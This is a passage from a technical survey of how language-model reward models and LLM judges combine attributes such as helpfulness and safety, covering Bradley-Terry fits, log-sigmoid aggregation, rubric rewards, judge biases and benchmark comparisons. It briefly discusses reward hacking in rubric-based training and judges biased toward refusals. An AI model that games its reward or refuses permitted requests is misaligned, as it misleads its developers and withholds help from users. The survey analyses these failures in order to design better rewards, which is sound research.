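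In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators barely notice A's advantages but easily see that B is better than C. Suppose the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. No reward fits these exactly, because the log-odds for A over C would have to be 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Most annotators choose correctly on all three pairs, but with equal numbers of each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit gives B a score of 0.33, A 0.27 and C 0. B ranks first because it has the highest average win rate, as the Borda result predicts.

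Passing the cycle test doesn't show that the reward is right. If annotators have a default preference for concise answers, and the preference adds a fixed amount $b_i$ to each response's appeal, then

$$r_i = \beta R_i^* + b_i$$

fits perfectly, where $R_i^*$ is the true reward. The habit becomes part of the reward, although designers who have a separate length head can remove it.

A model also passes the test when its annotators notice some attributes more than others, though its weights are distorted. Suppose annotators who checked everything would give correctness a weight of 2 and formatting a weight of 0.5, but they notice formatting fully and correctness only a fifth as well. The fitted weights are then 0.4 for correctness and 0.5 for formatting. Held-out labels from the same annotators won't reveal that correctness is under-weighted, because they made those choices with the same limited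 attention. The developer has to make errors easier to see, for example by hiring experts, allowing more time or showing the results of a fact-check. Xing advises being especially suspicious of near-even splits on pairs that matter for safety.

Xing applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. The part of the log-odds that no score can represent was 4.2% of the total, while sampling noise alone would give 2.5% on average. The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.008$), but $p$ rises to 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each model. The effect is also small, since the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and much of that was noise. The test compares models rather than individual responses, and the votes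 combine many prompts and people. The cycles may therefore come from differences between voters, and pairs of responses to one prompt could have larger cycles.

### What the fit recovers when the model is false

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded pairs without assuming that true scores exist. They give one condition under which the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. If the dataset draws the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt independently of each other, from distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$, the score is

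$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

A response that makes up 30% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones scores log 3, or 1.10. Another that makes up 10% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The predicted probability that the first is preferred to the second is $\sigma(1.79)$, or 86%, which is also how often it wins when the two are paired in the data.

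Developers can meet this condition by having one language model write good responses and another write bad ones, but the score then measures whatever distinguishes the two sources. If the good responses are also longer, length raises the score even though no annotator preferred longer responses. Human labels seldom meet the condition, but it isn't necessary, because the Bradley-Terry model also holds for other datasets with the same win rates.

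When no score reproduces the win rates, the fit gives the closest approximation. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted win rates. This divergence is the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset, so the result depends on which pairs the developer collected.

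In the example with unequal attention, removing the comparisons between B and C puts A first, although the annotators haven't changed. If the model were true, the choice of pairs would affect only the precision of the scores, provided that the comparisons still linked all the responses. When attribute weights are fitted, the result is the weighted sum closest to the labels on the collected pairs. Two teams with the same heads and annotators can therefore get different weights because one collected more safety pairs. Weights that depend on the prompt remove part of this problem, but not the part that comes from differences between annotators.

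### When one score makes up for another

Suppose response A scores 4 on helpfulness and −3 on safety, and response B scores 0.5 on both. With both weights set to 1, each response has a reward of 1. A larger safety weight would rank B first, but a high enough helpfulness score could still offset any safety failure. Whether that is acceptable depends on the attributes. A clearer explanation may make up for a little less warmth, but no degree of clarity makes up for recommending a fatal dose.

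Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the sum of scores with a sum of logarithms. For each attribute, the developer picks a reference response that is just good enough, and a response counts as good if annotators would prefer it to the reference. With a Bradley-Terry reward $r_k$ for each attribute, the probability of that is $\sigma(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}})$. If the judgments on different attributes are independent, the probability that a response is good on all of them is the product, and its logarithm is

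$$R(x,y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

If the scores in the example are already relative to the references, A gets $\log\sigma(4) + \log\sigma(-3) = -0.02 - 3.05 = -3.07$ and B gets $2\log\sigma(0.5) = -0.95$, so B wins. The slope of $\log\sigma(s)$ is $1-\sigma(s)$, which is near 1 for scores far below the reference and near 0 for scores far above it. For response A, a small increase in safety raises the sum about 53 times as much as an equal increase in helpfulness.

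The logarithm suits reinforcement learning because the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{R/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the factor $e^R$ is the probability that a response is good on every attribute, which is 0.39 for B and 0.05 for A. If the starting model writes both equally often, the trained model writes B about eight times as often as A.

The reference has to depend on the prompt because the labels don't determine the absolute level of a Bradley-Terry score. In tests on helpfulness alone, taking the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference gave worse results than using the raw reward, and subtracting the reference without taking the log-sigmoid made no difference.

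The references also replace the weights. With a lower reference for helpfulness, responses reach it sooner, and training then concentrates on safety. So the developer still has to set the balance between attributes, by choosing what score is good enough for each.

Wang and colleagues trained small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF and compared the log-sigmoid reward with the best of nine weighted sums. They counted a response as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both attributes. The log-sigmoid reward won more often, both in best-of-N selection with up to 191 responses and in reinforcement learning. It also won more often when the policy stayed close to the starting model, where there is little reward hacking. This suggests that the gain there came from no longer letting a high score on one attribute make up for a low score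 on the other.

The test favours the method because it counts a win only when both scores are high, which is the goal Wang and colleagues derived the formula from. A weighted sum might do better on a measure of what annotators prefer overall. The independence assumption also fails when two heads measure nearly the same thing. If a response has a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being correct, the formula gives it an 81% chance of being both, but the true figure is close to 90% if annotators barely distinguish the two.

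Scores from heads trained on ratings need rescaling before the log-sigmoid transformation. If they run from 0 to 1 and the reference is 0.5, the slope of the log-sigmoid varies only between 0.62 and 0.38, so the result is close to an ordinary sum. Multiplying the scores by 10 first would make failures count much more than successes, but the developer has to justify that factor, ideally by fitting it to preference labels.

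Two simpler options are to use the lowest score as the reward or to veto any response below a threshold. The table compares them on four responses, with a safety threshold of 0.

| Helpfulness, safety | Sum | Log-sigmoid sum | Lowest score | Sum with a safety veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, −3 | 1 | −3.07 | −3 | rejected |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −0.95 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3, −0.1 | 2.9 | −0.79 | −0.1 | rejected |
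| −3, −3 | −6 | −6.10 | −3 | rejected |

Using the lowest attribute score as the reward doesn't distinguish a response that fails on safety alone from one that fails on safety and another attribute. The lowest score is also sensitive to errors in the individual scores. If a response has the same true score on ten attributes and each head's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score is on average 1.5 points too low. With more heads, the reward increasingly depends on whichever head underestimates the most.

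A veto is the only one of these options that guarantees a minimum score, which suits a legal duty such as patient privacy. But it rejects a response that falls 0.1 short, even though that gap may be within the head's error, and if the head is wrong, a response can pass and still be unsafe. A veto works well in best-of-N selection if at least one response passes. In reinforcement learning, if all of a policy's responses fail, the policy gets no signal about which came closest, so the developer needs a penalty that grows with the shortfall.

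Some methods instead constrain the policy's average safety score. They typically maximise

$$s_{\text{help}} + \lambda\,(s_{\text{safe}} - \tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the required average, and raise $\lambda$ whenever the average is too low. For any single response this is still a weighted sum, so a very helpful response can still make up for a safety failure, and very safe responses elsewhere can offset it in the average. Choosing $\tau$ is also difficult. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier constrained method needed access to the true measure of quality to find its thresholds.

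A developer can test whether annotators make trade-offs or apply vetoes by fitting the same Bradley-Terry model to the transformed scores $\log\sigma(s_k - s_k^{\text{ref}})$, with the references fixed. The loss remains convex in the weights. If the transformed scores predict held-out labels better than the original scores do, annotators probably penalise failures more than a weighted sum of the original scores does. The test needs enough pairs in which one response is excellent on one attribute and poor on another.

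### Cyclic preferences

A single annotator can also have preferences that no reward represents. Raheja and Pochhi observe that cycles occur when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose an annotator prefers whichever response is better on more attributes, and three responses have these scores:

| Response | Correctness | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
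| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose response A beats B on correctness and clarity, B beats C on correctness and tone, and C beats A on clarity and tone. If the preferred response in each pair is the one that wins on more attributes, any reward must rank at least one pair wrongly or score all three responses equally.

A general preference model avoids this by taking both responses as input and predicting which one wins, without scoring either. There may then be no best response, so Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy gives each response a third of the time.

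The usual argument for a scalar reward is that it is simpler to optimise. Finding the best of 16 responses takes 16 scores, but comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. A tournament needs fewer, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses one to turn its model's pairwise choices into scores for reinforcement learning. But if preferences are cyclic, the winner of a knockout tournament can depend on which responses are paired first. The small misfit in the Chatbot Arena votes also suggests that a scalar reward often loses little by ignoring cycles. For a developer combining named attributes, another drawback of a general preference model is that it has no weights to inspect or change, unless the developer builds them in.

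## LLM judges as scorers and as replacements

Like a general preference model, a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses has no attribute weights that a developer can read or change. Developers can instead give an LLM judge a smaller task and keep control of the weights themselves.

| What the judge does | Who sets the weights | Can the developer inspect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each attribute, and a fit combines the scores | The people who supply the preference labels | Yes |
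| Gives one overall verdict | No one directly; they depend on the judge's training and prompt | Only by estimating them from many verdicts |
| Checks a written rubric with stated weights | The author of the rubric | Yes, if a formula adds up the results |
| Compares pairs, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the verdicts into scores | No one directly, as with an overall verdict | Only by estimating them from many verdicts |

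Go and colleagues used a language model only to score attributes and fitted the weights separately. ENCORE also uses a judge to rate attributes, but only to produce training data for its heads.

### Ten judges and a learned combination

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, combined the scores of ten judges. Each judge is a language model that uses a rubric to score one attribute from 0 to 4. The attributes are truthfulness, harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty, explanatory depth, instruction following, clarity, conciseness, logical consistency and creativity.

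The researchers ran the judges on 2,000 samples from UltraFeedback. No people rated the responses. Instead, a language model played 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each response, the researchers drew one persona at random and used its score out of 10 as the target. They then fitted a small neural network and a generalised additive model, which predicts the target as

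$$\hat y = \sum_{k=1}^{10} f_k(s_k).$$

Each $f_k$ is a smooth curve learned from the data. If every curve is a straight line, this is an ordinary weighted sum. A curved $f_k$ can make a rise in truthfulness from 1 to 2 count for more than a rise from 3 to 4. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the target that each method explains.

| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.578 |
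| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Mean of the ten judges, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.498 |
| Best single judge, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.353 |

Unlike the additive model, the neural network can learn interactions between attributes. Their results were nearly identical, which suggests that interactions hardly mattered here. The linear regression appears to take only the mean of the ten scores as input. If so, more than half of the neural network's gain over the plain mean comes from rescaling the mean, which doesn't change the order of any two responses.

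Much of the unexplained variation comes from the random choice of persona, which the judges' scores can't predict. When the target was the average of all 14 personas, the additive model's R² rose to 0.695. When the target was a single persona, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student.

The three least important judges were harmlessness, honesty and explanatory depth. Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked highest. Both models minimise squared error on ratings, so the Bradley-Terry loss is not the only one that can give a safety attribute low weight. Any method that fits weights to a target can do so if the target hardly depends on safety or if the responses hardly differ in safety.

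The importance measure is weak, though. Sprejer and colleagues used one minus the p-value of each judge's curve, which reflects statistical significance, not effect size. A small effect measured precisely can therefore get the same importance as a large effect measured roughly. A judge unrelated to the target would average 0.5 across many datasets, not 0. The p-value also depends on what a judge adds to the other nine, so honesty may rank low only because it overlaps with truthfulness. The ranking was stable over 20 runs with slightly different settings, but that doesn't show it would hold for other prompts or for human ratings.

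The researchers also tested the system's robustness to bad data by distorting some of the training labels. R² stayed above 0.50 with random noise of about 3 points in 30% of the labels. It fell below 0.40 when half of the labels came from personas that consistently rated up to 2 points too high or too low, or that squeezed their ratings into the range from 2 to 8. Preference labels would be less vulnerable to these last two distortions, because neither changes which of two responses an annotator rates higher.

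In a second test, they distorted the judges' scores by making them harsher, more generous or less extreme, or by shifting them all up or down. The R² of the plain mean fell by up to 40%, while the learned models stayed fairly stable. None of these distortions changes how a judge ranks the responses, so the test leaves out the more serious case of a judge that starts ranking them wrongly.

### The weights behind an overall verdict

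In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how LLM judges weigh attributes without instructions on how to weigh them. They collected 50,013 response pairs from 17 public datasets and asked 21 language models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, which response in each pair was better overall. They also asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, one attribute at a time and with the responses in both orders. The attribute questions alone took 182.7 million calls.

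The judges mostly agreed on how the responses differed, even when they picked different winners. After excluding two judges with severe position bias (a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the order), the researchers compared every pair of the remaining 19. Pairs that picked the same winner agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons, and pairs that picked different winners agreed on 85.9%. In one example, eight judges preferred home-workout plan A and eleven preferred plan B. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated plan A more insightful.

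The high average excludes comparisons in which either judge changed its answer when the order changed, and these are probably the difficult ones. Agreement is also lower on some important attributes. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2%, so an overall disagreement can still come from a disagreement about the facts.

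Cao and colleagues then used logistic regression to fit one weight per attribute to each judge's overall verdicts. This is the Bradley-Terry fit with fixed weights and the judge's verdicts as preference labels, except for an added intercept, which can absorb a tendency to pick response A. The weights predicted about 82% of the verdicts. Each judge's weights were nearly the same when fitted to separate halves of the data (reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99), but the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

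Switching to another judge can therefore change the trade-off between attributes, even if both judges detect the same differences between responses. A developer who replaces a judge with its successor should estimate the weights again. The estimates describe the judge's behaviour rather than its internal workings. A single set of weights also can't show whether safety affects the judge's choices more on dangerous prompts.

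The researchers also kept the judges' attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to each dataset's labels, which came from people in nine of the 17 datasets. Average accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from RM-Bench, where clear differences in style make the labels easy to predict, and without it the gain was 4.0 points. For four judges, Cao and colleagues compared fitted weights with two other ways of adapting a judge.

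| Judge | Unchanged | Six attributes named in the prompt | Weights fitted to the same six | Weights fitted to all 87 | Fine-tuned on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 66.8 | 68.6 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 68.1 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 68.5 |

With all 35,156 training labels, fine-tuning did best on three of the four judges. With only 256 labels per dataset, fitting the weights raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points, while fine-tuning changed it by −2.1 to +1.9 points.

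Naming the attributes in the prompt raised accuracy for every judge but did not reliably move the weights in the intended direction, so a prompt is a poor tool for setting an exact trade-off. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy rose by three points, but the similarity between the judge's weights and the target weights fell from 0.59 to 0.54, where 1 means identical direction.

### Rubrics with stated weights

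In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt has its own list of criteria with weights, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Negative weights go to things a response should avoid. If $g_k$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, the reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

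*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another common version, which divides $\sum_k w_k g_k$ by the sum of the positive weights and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose a user describes symptoms of a heart attack. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining the possible causes, 2 for plain language and −5 for recommending a dangerous dose of a drug.

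| Response | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|
| Only tells the user to call an ambulance | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Explains the causes in plain language but doesn't mention an ambulance | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Does all three but recommends the dangerous dose | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Meets none of the criteria | 0.33 | 0 |
| Only recommends the dangerous dose | 0 | 0 |

The numerator of the first formula is the second formula's weighted sum plus a constant for the prompt, so both formulas rank responses to the same prompt in the same order, except for ties created by the cut-off. In this example, the cut-off gives a useless response and a dangerous one the same reward. GRPO normalises rewards within each group of responses, so the two formulas give the same training signal where the cut-off has no effect.

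The first three responses tie because the rubric is a weighted sum, and two easy criteria make up for the missing ambulance advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this as a problem in training. It considers, as one alternative, grouping criteria so that a response earns the group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group.

A rubric's weights are applied exactly only if a formula combines the scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this explicit aggregation and compares it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives all the criteria, labelled by importance, and returns a single score. The developer doesn't have to tune weights with implicit aggregation. But results from JudgeProfile suggest that a judge may not apply the weights as written, and the single score doesn't show whether it did.

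Even with explicit aggregation, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines judges that score each criterion on a continuous scale. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to responses that cite a source and 0.1 to those that don't, but 0.6 to responses with a correct conclusion and 0.5 to the rest. The judge separates good from bad responses on both criteria, but with equal weights, citing a source adds 0.8 to the reward and being correct adds only 0.1. The paper proposes estimating a typical low and a typical high score from the current group of responses and removing differences beyond those two levels. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid the problem but discard information about how well a response meets each criterion.

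### Changes to the rubric and the order of responses

A rubric gives the developer control only if the judge follows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations with responses from Gemma and LLaMA models. The researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion but kept each conversation and response the same, so the verdict should have flipped every time. It flipped in only 16.8% of the Gemma cases and 32.2% of the LLaMA cases. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked their quality by hand. Some failures may still come from criteria that were not true opposites, but probably not most.

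An LLM judge's scores also depend on the numbers assigned to the rubric's levels. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of each scale but kept the description of every level, then converted the scores back. It compared the result with a second run of the same judge on the original scale, to account for chance variation. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement was no higher after reversing the scale than after repeating the original. The size of the loss varied, but no judge was completely unaffected.

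Reordering or paraphrasing a rubric can also change an LLM judge's scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested both changes with GPT-4o-mini. Scores tended to shift more with methods that give the rubric directly to the judge than with a method that first converts the rubric into a fixed specification and later adjusts the score distribution. The difference was smaller for short, simple rubrics.

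The effect of prompt wording also depends on the judge. *JudgeSense* (2026) found large differences between the most and least prompt-sensitive judges when they rated coherence. Converting the five-point ratings to yes or no, with 4 and 5 counting as yes, removed 58.6% of the prompt effect on average. A response that drops from 5 to 4 under a new prompt counts as yes both times, so the conversion hides the change without making the judge more reliable.

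Adding detail to a rubric doesn't always help. Earlier experiments cited in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to make judges agree more with people, while more complex rubrics tended to make them agree less. The paper itself found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people, so agreement among judges can't replace human labels.

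Judges that compare two responses can also have position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured it as how far the first response's win rate was from 50% when every pair was shown in both orders. The bias was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model. Of three newer reasoning models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was below 5 points, at 3.8. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also found less bias in large models, and almost none in models that reason at length, but it tested them on multiple-choice and document questions instead of judging.

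*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from the LLM judges of 2026, but all five 2026 judges it tested had a verbosity bias. A developer can reduce position bias in pairwise comparisons by asking for a verdict in both orders, and it can't occur when a judge scores one response at a time. Verbosity bias affects both kinds of judging, and changing the order doesn't remove it.

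The same paper also suggests that averaging several judges won't remove much of the bias. Averaging helps most when judges make different mistakes, but the LLM judges and a cheaper kind, called typed decision models, changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the prompt effects.

### Verdicts turned back into scores

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, but some judges only compare pairs. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* uses a Bradley-Terry fit to convert such comparisons into scores for training software agents. An agent makes several attempts to fix a bug, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the new code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. When every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and GRPO gets no signal, although some attempts may have come much closer than others.

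The researchers have the agent's own language model compare the failed attempts. It sees summaries of two attempts and a correct solution, then picks the attempt that made more useful progress and labels its preference slight, clear or strong. The instructions tell it to consider whether the agent searched the right files, gathered useful evidence, made plausible edits and failed in a way that it could recover from. The Bradley-Terry fit gives each attempt $i$ a free score $s_i$. Leaving out the penalty on large scores, it minimises

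$$\sum_{(i,j)} \alpha_{ij} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right),$$

where $i$ is the preferred attempt in each pair and $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of the preference. The penalty keeps the scores finite when the verdicts don't contradict one another.

The method then standardises the scores within the task, sets those near the average to zero and rescales the rest to lie between −0.15 and 0.15. An attempt that passes the tests still gets 1, so it always scores higher than one that fails. These adjustments to the scores discard much of the information about how strong each preference was. If there are only two failed attempts, the preferred one gets about 0.15 and the other about −0.15, whether the preference was slight or strong.

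The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test set of real software bugs, rose from 32.1% to 34.7% with a 14-billion-parameter model and from 34.4% to 35.5% with a 32-billion-parameter model. The second gain is smaller than the variation between evaluation runs, but accuracy improved in all six combinations of model, training length and software benchmark. Random rewards of the same size did not produce the gains, so the verdicts evidently carried some information.

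Here the Bradley-Terry model gives each attempt a score instead of fitting attribute weights, so it doesn't estimate how much evidence or edits affected the judge's verdicts. A developer could estimate this by asking the judge about each quality separately and fitting weights to its overall verdicts, as Cao and colleagues did.

### Judges compared with trained reward models

Early comparisons favoured trained reward models. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced ENCORE, reports scores on RewardBench's safety tasks of 88.5 for ENCORE, 81.6 for Claude 3.5 and 80.8 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o preferred the refusal in only 39.0% of the Do Not Answer pairs, compared with 91.9% for ENCORE, but it did better on harmless requests that only look dangerous, scoring 95.6% to ENCORE's 72.4%. So a large part of the gap in the overall safety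 score came from a different trade-off between refusing and helping, which a different prompt or a refitted weight might have changed.

RewardBench 2 is harder. For most tasks, a reward model has to find the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues tested trained reward models and LLM judges in 2025. Each judge could rate the responses one by one or pick the best of the four, and the table uses whichever method worked better.

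| Model | Average of six categories | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (trained reward model) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit 72B (judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

An 8-billion-parameter reward model had the highest average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 12 points in maths, where working through the problem helps. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found the same pattern with long responses. Trained classifiers, which output a score directly, did better overall, but generative models exceeded 90% on mathematical reasoning, where most classifiers reached about 70%.

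A judge with a general bias toward refusals would also score well on safety in RewardBench 2, because each safety task has one response that declines the request and three that comply. The factuality test set includes only responses whose accuracy two language models agreed on, which may favour judges that make the same mistakes as those models.

Generative reward models write a critique before giving a verdict, as a prompted judge can, but developers train them on preference labels, as they would a classifier. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared all three kinds on seven test sets. The table gives the average accuracy of some of the best models of each kind and size.

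| Model | Kind | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | 74.6 |
| RM-NLHF 32B | Generative reward model | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 72.3 |
| INF-ORM 70B | Classifier | 71.8 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Classifier | 68.7 |
| RM-NLHF 7B | Generative reward model | 63.4 |

RM-NLHF is the paper's own model. At 7 or 8 billion parameters, the classifier did better, but generative reward models improved much more with size. The comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2, the best classifier in Malik and colleagues' results, so it doesn't show that prompted judges now outperform classifiers in general.

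Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. On RewardBench 2, this paper reports 71.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.7 for INF-ORM, while Malik and colleagues report 79.5 and 76.5, which reverses their order. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts and how the responses are presented. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved considerably since, so the results are better evidence of each approach's strengths than of which one leads today.

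A high test score also doesn't guarantee good results in training. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and performance in best-of-N selection. In PPO training with 17 reward models, the scores distinguished poor reward models from decent ones but not decent ones from the best. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. The experiment used only trained reward models, so it doesn't show whether an LLM judge from another developer would cause the same problem.

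### Labels, cost and control

An LLM judge that gives overall verdicts is attractive mainly because it needs no preference labels, so a developer can write a prompt and start training the same day. But the judge's trade-offs between attributes then become the reward, and without human labels nobody can tell how far they differ from what annotators or designers want.

Fitting attribute weights takes few labels, so avoiding labels altogether saves relatively little. Cao and colleagues tested nine judges on three datasets and found that the gains from fitting the weights levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. Most projects can afford a few hundred comparisons, and a developer can fit the weights on some and check the result on the rest. Very small samples are risky because, with 32 labels per dataset, the fitted weights made two of the four judges slightly less accurate. Even a few hundred pairs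 may include too few that differ in a rare attribute such as safety.

Running the judge can cost more than collecting the labels. Comparing two responses on 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls, while using six attributes takes 12. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, six attributes kept most of the gain, although choosing them required the full set first. During reinforcement learning, a step with 100 prompts, eight responses to each and ten separately judged criteria needs 8,000 calls. A reward model with ten heads needs 800 passes through its backbone and generates no text. Developers can reduce the cost by having a judge rate a large dataset once and training heads on the ratings, as ENCORE does. The heads then reproduce the judge's mistakes as well as its knowledge, but the weights that combine their scores stay outside the judge, so the developer can inspect them, refit them or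 raise the weight on safety.
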